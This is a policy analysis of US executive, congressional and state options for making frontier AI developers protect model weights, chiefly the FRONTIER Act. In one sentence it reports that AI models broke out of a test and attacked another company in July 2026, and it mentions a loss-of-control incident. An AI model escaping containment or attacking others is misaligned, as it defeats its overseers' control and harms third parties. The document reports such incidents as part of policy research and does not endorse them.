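A developer can avoid all these conditions by not selling to the government. Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, about what Google reportedly spent to train a single model, Gemini Ultra. If meeting the Pentagon's standard cost much more than that, a company with plenty of commercial customers might reasonably decline the contract. A developer that publishes its weights, or a laboratory that sells nothing yet, may have no federal contract to lose.

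Even a willing contractor may have to protect only some of its models. Suppose the Pentagon buys a special version of a commercial model. Section 1513 plausibly covers the commercial original as a component in the product's development, and a thief who steals the original gets nearly the same thing. But a foreign government may well most want to steal a newer, more capable model that the developer uses only internally, and the section would not cover that model because the Pentagon has not acquired it.

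The government could narrow this gap by authorising developers for federal use, an option set out by Mitch and colleagues at RAND. It already runs a similar scheme for cloud services, called FedRAMP, in which an independent assessor checks a service against federal security controls and agencies can rely on the result instead of each repeating the work. Claude passed at the scheme's highest level in June 2025. FedRAMP authorises a particular service, whereas an authorisation for developers could cover every place a company keeps frontier weights, including its training clusters. A company would get access to the whole federal market in return for meeting one standard, admitting assessors and reporting thefts.

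A president could probably start such a scheme for civilian agencies under the 1949 Act, but under the Sixth Circuit's reading he would need Congress to extend it to models the government doesn't buy. The scheme could also be hard to enforce against a leading developer whose model an agency badly wants. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and the Pentagon went on negotiating after designating the company. An agency in that position will be tempted to waive the standard, and with only a few frontier developers, it may have no alternative.

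## What a statute can do that an executive order cannot

Congress can impose a duty on a developer that sells nothing to the government, exports nothing and doesn't want to cooperate. The Constitution almost certainly gives Congress the power to apply all three parts of the sample duty to every company above the threshold of 10^26 operations.

### The commerce power

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce "with foreign Nations, and among the several States". The Supreme Court reads this to cover goods and services that cross a border, the networks that carry them, and local economic activity that, in total, substantially affects trade between states. A company that trains a model on imported chips and sells access to it nationwide is plainly covered.

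A model that a developer uses only internally is a slightly harder case. The closest precedent is *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), about an Ohio farmer who grew more wheat than his federal quota allowed and meant to use the extra on his own farm. The Court upheld his penalty because farmers who grow their own wheat buy less of it, and together they affect the national price. A company that writes its software with an unreleased model, instead of paying others for the work, affects a national market in much the same way.

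The Court has set some limits on the commerce power. In 1995 it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools because carrying a gun is not an economic activity. In 2012 five justices concluded that the power doesn't let Congress make people buy health insurance, since that would force them into a market they had stayed out of. Neither ruling would help a frontier developer much, because training a large model is a very expensive economic activity and the sample duty applies only to companies that choose to train one.

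### From a bill to a duty

A bill has to pass the House and the Senate in identical form, and the president has to sign it unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes. A security statute then typically directs an agency to work out the technical details in a regulation. The agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the agency must answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule. Inspectors can then check for compliance, and the agency can fine companies that fall short. A company that objects can ask a court to decide whether the agency went beyond the statute, skipped a required step or ignored a serious problem.

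An agency can issue rules under a statute quickly when Congress wants it to. In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue security rules for high-risk chemical plants, and let the rules take effect before the department had finished considering comments. The department issued them in April 2007. It could fine a plant that broke the rules up to $25,000 a day, and could order the plant to shut down if it kept refusing to comply. But Congress had taken five years after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to pass the law.

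| | Executive order | Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Federal officials, and companies only where other law gives the president power over them | Anyone within Congress's powers, including every frontier developer in the country |
| Source of power | The president's executive power, or an existing statute | The powers the Constitution gives Congress, here mainly over commerce |
| Penalties | Dismissal of officials; for companies, only penalties that a statute already provides | Fines, shutdown orders or prison, as Congress chooses |
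| Money | Only what Congress has already provided | Congress can fund inspectors, usually through a separate spending law |
| Speed | Can take effect on signature | Months or years to pass, and often a year or more of rulemaking |
| Permanence | Until this president or a later one changes it | Until Congress repeals it or it reaches its own expiry date |
| Review by courts | Courts ask whether the president had the power; outsiders usually can't enforce the order | Courts ask whether the statute is constitutional and the agency followed it; outsiders can sometimes sue over a missed deadline |
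| Effect on state law | None, unless a statute gives the president that power | Can displace conflicting state law |

A statute depends on the executive branch to enforce it. Courts rarely order an agency to inspect a particular company, so a president who dislikes a law can weaken it considerably by leaving inspectors' posts empty. A statute with an expiry date can also lapse without a vote to repeal it, as the chemical-plant law did.

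### The lapse of the chemical-plant law

CISA ran the programme, called the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS). According to *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, about 45,000 American facilities handled hazardous chemicals in 2023. CISA had classed about 3,200 of them as high-risk. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 performance standards, on matters such as fencing, computer security and background checks, and CISA was supposed to inspect the facility every two years.

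Congress had extended the programme four times with support from both parties, according to HSToday's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess*. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 to extend it for another two years. Senator Rand Paul objected when colleagues tried to bring the bill up on 26 July, and the Senate left for its summer recess. The programme's authority expired on 28 July.

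Paul said the programme burdened businesses, kept new firms out of the industry and duplicated other agencies' work. He had a point about duplication. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) explains that GAO compared the standards with eight other federal chemical security programmes and found some overlap with six. But GAO also found that the law left out certain facilities.

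The lapse is close to a natural experiment on what legal power adds, because CISA had the same inspectors and the same plants to worry about on the day it happened. The regulation was still on the books, but CISA could no longer enforce it or require a plant to report its chemicals, admit an inspector or follow the security plan it had already agreed to. President Biden could have ordered the inspectors to keep visiting, but any plant manager could have turned them away.

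CISA had been making about 160 inspections a month and finding security gaps in more than a third of them, according to *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). At that rate, it would have made about 6,400 inspections between the lapse and December 2026 and found gaps in more than 2,000.

Plants also lost the ability to have staff checked against the government's terrorist watchlist, which private companies can't search themselves. CISA had been continuously checking about 500,000 people, with some 9,000 new names a month. Murray, who ran the programme and was arguing for its renewal, wrote that CISA would probably have caught a suspected terrorist during the first four months of the lapse. That looks somewhat overstated, because she reports "more than 10" people with possible terrorist ties since vetting began in 2015, or perhaps one or two a year. But the vetting cost only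 about $500,000 a year, and the chemical companies and trade associations that GAO interviewed called its loss their biggest security problem since the lapse.

CISA still offers voluntary help through ChemLock, which Murray described as "in no way a replacement". CISA's active chemical security staff fell from 214 in the 2024 fiscal year to 52 in 2025. The lapse contributed by making these posts easy to cut, but CISA also cut staff more widely in 2025. In its proposed budget for 2026, the administration gave the programme's expiry as a reason to remove $40.0 million and 178 posts, and it would have ended ChemLock too, according to Chemical Facility Security News (2026).

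More than three years later, Congress has not restored the programme. In September 2026, GAO recommended that CISA find a way to offer voluntary watchlist checks and, if it lacks the power to do so, ask Congress for it. CISA rejected the recommendation. Congress could restore the legal authority with one vote, but CISA would need much longer to rebuild the inspection force.

None of this measures how much less safe the plants became. CISA told GAO in June 2026 that it had never assessed the effect, and it no longer keeps the old inspection data in a form that GAO could readily review. Some plants have probably kept up everything in their plans, but the government has no reliable way to find out which ones.

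Expiry dates cause trouble for other laws too. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Paul, who now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, won't accept a long-term renewal of a 2015 cybersecurity law unless it includes a provision on speech. If Congress put an expiry date in an AI security statute, developers deciding whether to spend heavily on SL4 or SL5 would have to guess whether the law would still be in force when construction finished.

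### What makes a security law work

RAND's 2025 study of security rules, by Mitch and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to learn from other industries. They chose regimes that apply mainly to organisations outside government in the United States and that differ in who runs them, what they protect and whether joining is voluntary. They count seven regimes, but their overview lists eight: chemical plants, the electric grid, nuclear power, classified contract work, defence contractors' computers, cloud services, health records and payment cards. They also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity in early 2025.

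They conclude that a regime needs four elements, and that it works less well when any of them is weak.

First, a statute can provide institutional capacity, meaning legal authority, staff and expertise. The electricity industry ran its own voluntary reliability standards for decades, but some utilities didn't fully follow them. The industry body itself asked for legal backing, and Congress made the standards enforceable in 2005, two years after a huge blackout. But legal authority isn't enough without staff. The health department's team investigating breaches of medical privacy shrank by 30 percent between 2010 and 2023, and at one point had only 60 investigators, while complaints rose substantially. The Pentagon agency that checks how contractors protect classified information carries out less than 40 percent of its required inspections, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026).

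A regime also needs clear security requirements and a way to verify that companies meet them. The evidence on verification is the most useful for AI, because frontier developers now mostly vouch for their own security. The Pentagon used to let contractors attest to their own cybersecurity. When auditors examined a sample of contractors in 2019, they found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Health regulators found similar problems when they began auditing organisations that had previously assessed themselves.

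The last element is enforcement. Regulators in these industries rarely use their heaviest penalties and usually start with a plan and a deadline for fixing the problem. A company has more reason to meet that deadline if the regulator can fine it or, as with a nuclear plant, take away its licence.

Mitch and colleagues then sketched four approaches for AI and rated them.

| Approach | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
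|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces under a new statute | High | High | High |
| Authorisation of developers for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

This version of the statute would impose all three parts of the sample duty, including the 72-hour deadline. It would also set lighter duties for models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

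These ratings are judgements by the researchers, who say they could not establish which regimes produce the best security, because regulated companies publish so little about their performance. The ranking on compliance still seems right, since only the statute applies to a developer that does not want to take part. The "high" rating for security depends more on assumptions. A statute can let a regulator demand protection against foreign states, but it can't supply engineers who know how to build that protection or inspectors who can recognise it.

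### What experts expect from legislation

Another RAND team found much less enthusiasm for mandatory rules. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran a Delphi study, a survey that repeats its questions over several rounds so that panelists can reconsider their answers. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 American experts in AI technology and policy judged whether each of 11 kinds of legal and policy measure would push developers to make a catastrophe less likely.

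The panel was unsure of the value and feasibility of most of the measures, and grew more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. It favoured incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and voluntary safety standards. It considered mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors the least promising. It also thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years.

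This seems to conflict with an earlier, larger survey. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts in fields including AI safety, critical infrastructure and biological weapons on 27 measures. The top measures were incident reporting with sharing of security information, outside audits before release, and risk assessments before release, with agreement above 60 percent in all four areas of risk.

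The two results can both be right because the surveys covered different questions. The larger one covered whether experts thought audits would work and were technically possible. RAND's panel was judging laws and policies, so an expert could think audits valuable and still doubt that Congress would require them or write the requirement well. The panel answered before Congress told the Pentagon in December 2025 to write security standards for the AI it buys, and before the hacking incidents of 2026. Forecasts made by 24 people in early 2025 are weak evidence about what Congress might do now. Their doubts about mandatory rules deserve more attention, since the experience of other industries supports some of them.

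### The case for waiting

One objection is that the rules would soon be out of date. Under the chemical programme, the department went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and some plants found it no longer relevant to them. AI changes much faster than chemical plants do. The usual reply is that Congress should set the goal in the statute and leave the measures to a regulation, which an agency can revise without a new vote. This helps only if the agency revises it. CISA had finally begun preparing tougher physical and cybersecurity standards for chemical plants when its authority expired.

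A security duty could also cost small firms too much. Many businesses, particularly start-ups with fewer than 50 employees, say that the rules for classified and defence work keep them out of the market, and small medical practices have struggled to complete the risk assessments that privacy law requires. The threshold in the sample duty mostly avoids this problem, because a company that can pay for such a large training run can also pay for security staff. As computing gets cheaper, smaller firms will reach the threshold, so an agency would need the power to raise it.

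Large developers might also shape the rules to suit themselves, which is a serious risk in a field where most of the experts work for a handful of companies. When the electricity industry drafted its own cybersecurity standards, a government review found that they didn't fully cover recognised best practice. AI companies could leave similar gaps, or could favour expensive procedures that they already follow and newcomers can't afford. Voluntary agreements don't avoid this risk, given that Meta's chief executive reportedly drafted the September accord. Under a statute, the agency would at least have to publish its draft and respond to criticism.

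Mitch and colleagues also raise the concern that strict rules could slow American companies while Chinese companies operate without such rules. This is a stronger argument against rules on training or release than against a duty to protect model weights, because a Chinese competitor would gain a great deal from stealing the weights.

Finally, they noted in 2025 that there was little precedent for a security failure at an AI company causing serious harm to the public. That was a reasonable argument for waiting, but it is harder to make after July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked another company.

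### How much Congress can leave to an agency

Congress can leave the details to an agency to keep rules from going out of date, but it has to say enough about what the agency should do. The Constitution gives "all legislative Powers" it grants to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress can't delegate them. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has asked whether the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who fills in the details.

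The test is lenient. The Court has only twice struck down a statute for giving the executive branch too much lawmaking power, both times in 1935. One of those laws let the president approve "codes of fair competition" that trade groups had drafted, and set almost no criteria for what made a code fair. In 2001, the Court unanimously upheld a statutory instruction to set air-quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a telephone subsidy asked for a stricter test and lost 6–3. The three dissenters, Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito, would have struck the scheme down.

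A statute could direct the Commerce Department to set whatever standards are needed to stop foreign states from stealing the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, taking cost and feasibility into account. Because it would specify a goal, the companies covered and the factors to weigh, it would very likely survive a nondelegation challenge. A statute telling the department to make frontier AI "safe" by any means it thought suitable would be much riskier, and would also invite a challenge under the major questions doctrine.

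Congress has less freedom to delegate to a private group than to a federal agency. It can let such a group draft standards, as the electricity industry's standards body still does, if a federal agency decides whether they become binding. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role in running the subsidy because the company answered to the Federal Communications Commission. So if Congress wanted developers to follow the SL5 Task Force's standard, the safest approach would be for the Commerce Department to adopt the standard, and each later revision, through its own rulemaking.

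## What a federal security statute would have to contain

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would create an Under Secretary for AI Security in the Commerce Department who could write such a rule. The official would have power to regulate how frontier developers manage catastrophic risks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026. The July text fully covers one part of the sample duty, reporting a theft within 72 hours. It falls short on the security standard and on inspection, but Congress could fix both with a few extra sentences.

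### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". Phrases like this tie a law to Congress's power to regulate commerce. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down the ban on guns near schools partly because it lacked such a phrase. Congress then added one, and lower courts have upheld the new version. A frontier developer's business so obviously crosses state lines that the phrase will rarely matter.

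The bill defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. The sample duty uses the same threshold. But developers save copies of a model throughout training, and a copy from the middle of the run may not yet have passed 10^26. Under a literal reading of the bill, stealing that copy wouldn't count as stealing a frontier model's weights, even though a thief with enough chips could finish the training.

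The Under Secretary can raise the threshold but can't lower it. Raising it makes sense as computing gets cheaper. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could be dangerous and still stay outside the law until Congress amended it. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider these efficiency gains, even though they are mostly a reason to lower the threshold.

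The bill sorts developers into three tiers by revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to enter a higher tier, and it keeps the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Revenue | AI spending | Main duties at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents |
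| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety plan; hire an auditor every year; register with the Under Secretary |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough |

Suppose a company called Alder sells a popular AI assistant, and over three years it has earned $9 billion in revenue and spent $7 billion on AI. Its revenue is high enough for the top tier but its spending isn't, so it is a large developer. Suppose another company, Birch, is a research laboratory that has spent $4 billion of its investors' money on a model more capable than Alder's, and has earned $20 million in revenue. Birch stays in the lowest tier because its revenue is so small.

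So Birch would have to report the theft of its weights but would have no duty to plan how to prevent it. A foreign intelligence service might well prefer Birch's model as a target. The revenue test presumably protects small businesses, but a company that has spent $4 billion on AI can afford security staff. A security statute should drop the revenue test for protecting weights and apply the planning duty to anyone who trains a large enough model.

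### A company's own plan and a government standard

Section 4 of the bill requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework, within a year of enactment. The plan must cover nine subjects, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and responds to incidents. Another is "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". This covers only nonpublic weights, which gives developers of open models the exception they need.

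Unlike the September accord, this makes a company's promises enforceable, but the company still chooses what to promise. If a developer's plan keeps its weights on an isolated network and an engineer leaves a copy on an ordinary server, the developer has broken the law. Another developer whose plan promises only passwords and antivirus software complies by providing both, though its weights are far easier to steal. A developer can also rewrite its plan to drop a promise, and has 30 days after a significant change to publish its reasons.

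A government standard could reverse the outcome. If the law required SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, the second developer would be breaking the law even if it followed its plan faithfully. The first might still comply if a single misplaced copy didn't breach the rule.

Section 3 might turn the first kind of duty into the second. It gives the Under Secretary 180 days to issue regulations "establishing minimum requirements" for the plans, which must at least address all nine subjects, and requires an annual review of those regulations. An ambitious Under Secretary could require every plan to protect weights to SL3.

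A developer would have two decent objections. First, it could argue that a minimum requirement for a plan governs what the plan discusses, not how strong the protection must be. Section 4 requires only "information relating to how" the developer handles cybersecurity, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls the rulemaking power "narrow". Second, nothing in section 4 requires a plan to meet the section 3 regulations, and the penalty clause covers only violations of section 4. The summary describes the plans as conforming to the section 3 requirements, but as a sponsor's summary, it isn't law.

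The government would reply that minimum requirements are pointless if nobody has to meet them. A court would probably accept this, because judges avoid readings that leave a provision without effect. They would be less likely to accept that a "narrow" power over the contents of plans lets an official require SL5, the level meant to stop the most capable states. Under *Loper Bright*, they would decide the question without deferring to the Commerce Department.

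The bill's focus on catastrophe limits the regulations too. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping to make or release a weapon, committing certain harmful acts without human oversight, or escaping control. The definition covers risks from storing a model as well as using it, so it includes the risk that someone could use a stolen model to help build a biological weapon. It doesn't cover the developer's own loss when a competitor steals a valuable but harmless model.

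Congress could settle most of this by adding a sentence to section 4 that requires developers to meet the security standards the Under Secretary sets for model weights. It should also decide what happens if the regulations are late. Delay is likely because the bill requires a full round of public comment within the 180 days. As written, companies' plans come due after a year whether or not any minimum standards exist.

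### Auditors and verifiers

Every large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it followed its plan. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor access to the staff, systems and records that the audit reasonably needs, but it can require the auditor to work on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits reduce the risk that spies use the audit to get in.

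The audit covers only whether a developer follows its plan, so the developer with just passwords and antivirus software would pass. Only very large developers must also have the quality of their plan assessed. They must hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary, which reports at least every six months. The verifier tests whether the plan achieves what the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. Alder would never face this test, because it is a large developer and not a very large one.

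If the verifier finds a weakness, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do about it, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate. The bill penalises a developer that fails to respond, but doesn't clearly penalise one that responds with an inadequate fix. However, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

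The verification duty also can't start until a year after the Under Secretary has licensed a verifier that can take on a client, and no industry of such verifiers exists yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a different proposal that relies on private assessors, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories and suggests that government-run assessments could be faster and more independent. That seems right for the security of model weights in particular, because the government knows more than any private firm about how foreign spies operate.

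The bill gives no government official the right to enter a data centre, though the Under Secretary can order an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time and read the verifier's unredacted report. Registration wouldn't help an official find a data centre either, since a company has to list its offices but not where it keeps weights. Congress would need to add a right of entry, within constitutional limits on searches, and money for inspectors to deliver the part of the sample duty that requires developers to admit them. The bill provides no funding beyond the registration fees, which are supposed to cover only the cost of registration.

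### Theft reports

The reporting clause is the strongest of the three. It covers every frontier developer, including Birch, and it treats any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights as a "critical safety incident", even if nobody copied them. The developer must tell the Under Secretary within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

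The definition also includes loss of control over a model, which would probably have covered the July break-in at Hugging Face. The definition would less clearly cover April's reported breach of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, because the outsiders gained access to the running model but not necessarily to its weights.

The duty may produce little from Birch, because Birch has no legal obligation to watch for intruders and the 72 hours don't begin until it finds one. An employee might know more than the company admits, but the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. ARI is right about violations, though the bill does let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. A Birch engineer could therefore report a theft, but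 she would have no equivalent channel for reporting that the company had knowingly published false statements about a new model's risks. The bill wouldn't protect her from losing her job in either case.

### What a violation would cost

The bill sets maximum penalties and counts each day of a continuing violation separately. Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that someone has copied its weights. Its report is due on 4 March, but it files the report 30 days late, on 3 April.

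| Violation | Maximum for one day | Maximum for 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Operating a frontier model without registering (large developers) | $10,000 | $300,000 |
| One violation of the planning, audit or reporting duties, such as the late report | $1 million | $30 million |
| Defying an emergency order | $10 million | $300 million |

A company at the bottom of the very large tier has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years. A $30 million penalty is 0.3 percent of that, so it might be tempted to delay disclosing bad news until after a share sale. The $10 million daily penalty for defying an order is slightly more than the company's average daily spending on AI. Anyone who wilfully violates an emergency order faces up to ten years in prison.

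The Under Secretary can't impose any of these penalties. The US Attorney General has to sue for them, although a state attorney general who has signed up to receive the reports can also sue over violations of the planning, audit, verification and reporting duties. The states' role is a useful safeguard because a president who disliked the law could tell the Justice Department, but not a state, to ignore it. However, a federal suit over the same violation would put the state's suit on hold, even if federal lawyers pursued theirs slowly.

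### Emergency orders

Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This power would cover developers in all three tiers.

The Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement. Normally the developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem before the order, but the Secretary can skip this step if the danger is too imminent. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of receiving the request. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, or until seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 40 and the Secretary has five days left to issue a final order. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new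 finding based on the facts at that time.

A developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which can overturn it as arbitrary or unlawful. The developer can't challenge a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without a final order, no court will review whether the facts justified it. A single provisional order could last longer than the 18 days Anthropic's Fable 5 was under export controls in June.

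Even so, Section 8 would give developers much more protection than export law gave Anthropic. The Secretary would have to show the developer the evidence, carry the burden of proof at the hearing and send Congress a copy of the order within three days. Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That limit might not have stopped the June letter, because Commerce could argue that it was worried about foreign military intelligence, not catastrophe. Anthropic could answer that Commerce feared the model would be used as a cyber weapon, which falls within the bill's definition of catastrophic risk.

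An emergency order can lift its restrictions for a model that has "specified safeguards or security measures". This is the clearest power in the bill for an official to tell a company how to protect its weights. The Secretary could, for instance, forbid Birch to use its model until the weights were on an isolated network. But the power is poorly suited to preventing theft. Section 8 lets the Secretary suspend development, deployment and use, but not storage, and stored weights can be copied even when the model is not in use. A security statute needs a power to order a company to secure, move or destroy the copies it holds.

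### Rival bills and blueprints

The alternatives differ mainly in who examines a model and whether the government can stop it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most recent: the SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a revised FRONTIER Act, which Trahan summarised on 19 November. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that Reuters reported in September. The Institute for Security and Technology commented on a blueprint that OpenAI published in June. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced an older bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, in September 2025.

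| Proposal | Who examines the model or its developer | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Yes, temporarily, in an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department, with outside reviewers | Yes, when the danger is serious and immediate |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Yes, because each advanced model needs approval before release |
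| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | Yes, if the developer doesn't take part in its testing programme |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and private assessors | No |

Most of these proposals focus on release, but weights need protection earlier. A thief can steal them as soon as training ends, or before, and a developer may use its best model internally for months before releasing it. The regulator under the MONITOR Act could perhaps refuse approval to a company with poor security, but a developer that kept its model in-house and never asked for approval might escape that check.

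The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, but it sets a minimum penalty of $1 million a day where the FRONTIER Act sets a maximum. It also lets the Energy Department demand a developer's code and weights for testing. Officials could then examine a model more closely than any auditor would, but spies could try to steal the extra copy from a government computer. The department's laboratories do have long experience of guarding nuclear secrets.

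OpenAI's blueprint would make testing by CAISI mandatory, but CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the tests weren't finished by a deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology concludes that the requirement's force would depend on how well CAISI's staff and tools let it keep up. The Institute identifies liability for severe harms as the backstop. Liability would do little about theft, because a victim would have to trace an attack to a stolen model and then trace the theft to the developer's carelessness.

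The Senate draft would combine a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care, which is a general legal obligation to act with reasonable caution. That duty could cover weight security without a technical standard, since a court could find it careless to leave a dangerous model's weights on an ordinary server. But developers would learn what the law required only after someone had sued, and the first case might take years.

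Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make keeping a dangerous model off the market legally harder than it is now.

Two proposals come closer to the sample duty. The regulator that the RAND researchers sketched in their 2025 study would impose all three parts. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from November, would give federal science, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to agree on a scale of AI hazard levels, with required safeguards for each, much as the Energy Department classifies nuclear facilities. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies, on the model of federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants.

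A hazard scale has an advantage over both the FRONTIER Act's plans and the sample duty's single threshold because it ties the level of security required to the danger of the model. Six months looks optimistic, however, because agencies writing the rules for the top of the scale would face the same disagreement as RAND's experts over what would stop an attack by a leading state.

### Supporters and critics

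*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) presents the bill as a risk-based national framework. In *ICYMI* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan), Nicholas Garcia of the consumer group Public Knowledge argues that voluntary guardrails aren't enough and calls for binding rules while companies develop models, before they release them and afterwards. Public Knowledge called the bill the best proposal so far.

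The bill has good practical reasons to rely on company plans. Developers could start writing them immediately, while an agency with no staff would need time to write a competent standard. The plans would also show the agency what different companies do. And a bad government standard could be worse than none if it forced companies to spend money on measures that don't stop theft.

Critics answer that companies shouldn't write their own rules. In a September letter to Senate leaders, published by ARI (2026), a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked for the government to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". Public Knowledge, which supported the July bill, also signed, so at least one of the bill's supporters wanted more than it clearly provides. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat and a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act,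 makes the same complaint in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). But her outline also relies on safety frameworks, so its value for weight security would depend on who decides what the frameworks must contain.

The critics have the better argument about weights, because a company bears only part of the harm from a theft and so will tend to promise less security than the public needs. Congress could also use the two approaches in sequence, requiring plans immediately and instructing the Under Secretary to issue a binding standard two years later, starting with the SL1 and SL2 measures on which experts largely agree.

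The other main objection is to displacing state law. The FRONTIER Act developed from a June draft called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so many state AI laws. The July bill also displaces some state laws. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revision leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the SAFE AI and MONITOR Acts.

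### Where the bills stand

The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the science committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, wanted a committee to amend and vote on the bill in September, with new language on containing models. Neither committee had acted by then.

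In a November release carried by Targeted News Service, Trahan summarized her revised bill and promised the full text later. Jacobs released an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The outline had become a discussion draft by 4 December. Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act that week. Senators were still negotiating their September draft when Reuters reported on it, and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill has not passed the Senate.

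This Congress ends in four weeks, on 3 January 2027, and every bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. That is too little time for a contested bill of this size unless its sponsors can attach it to something Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill. Sponsors can reintroduce the same text in the new Congress, but it gets a new number and has to start again in committee.

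## State laws on frontier models

California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws that closely resemble the FRONTIER Act. Each requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for securing their model weights. None sets a security standard or lets state officials inspect data centres. Developers have to report stolen weights only if the theft leads to death or injury.

### Where the states get their power

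A state legislature can regulate AI companies under its general power to protect health and safety, which lawyers call the police power. Building codes and restaurant inspections rest on the same power. This power also applies to companies based elsewhere that do business in the state.

New York already uses this power to regulate computer security at banks. Since 2017 its Department of Financial Services has required the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses to use multifactor authentication, encrypt sensitive data and report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. The department checks compliance through examinations and can fine companies that don't comply. These rules are roughly the sample duty applied to a different industry. But a frontier developer needs no state licence, so a legislature would first have to give an agency similar power over AI companies.

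### Three laws with one clause on weights

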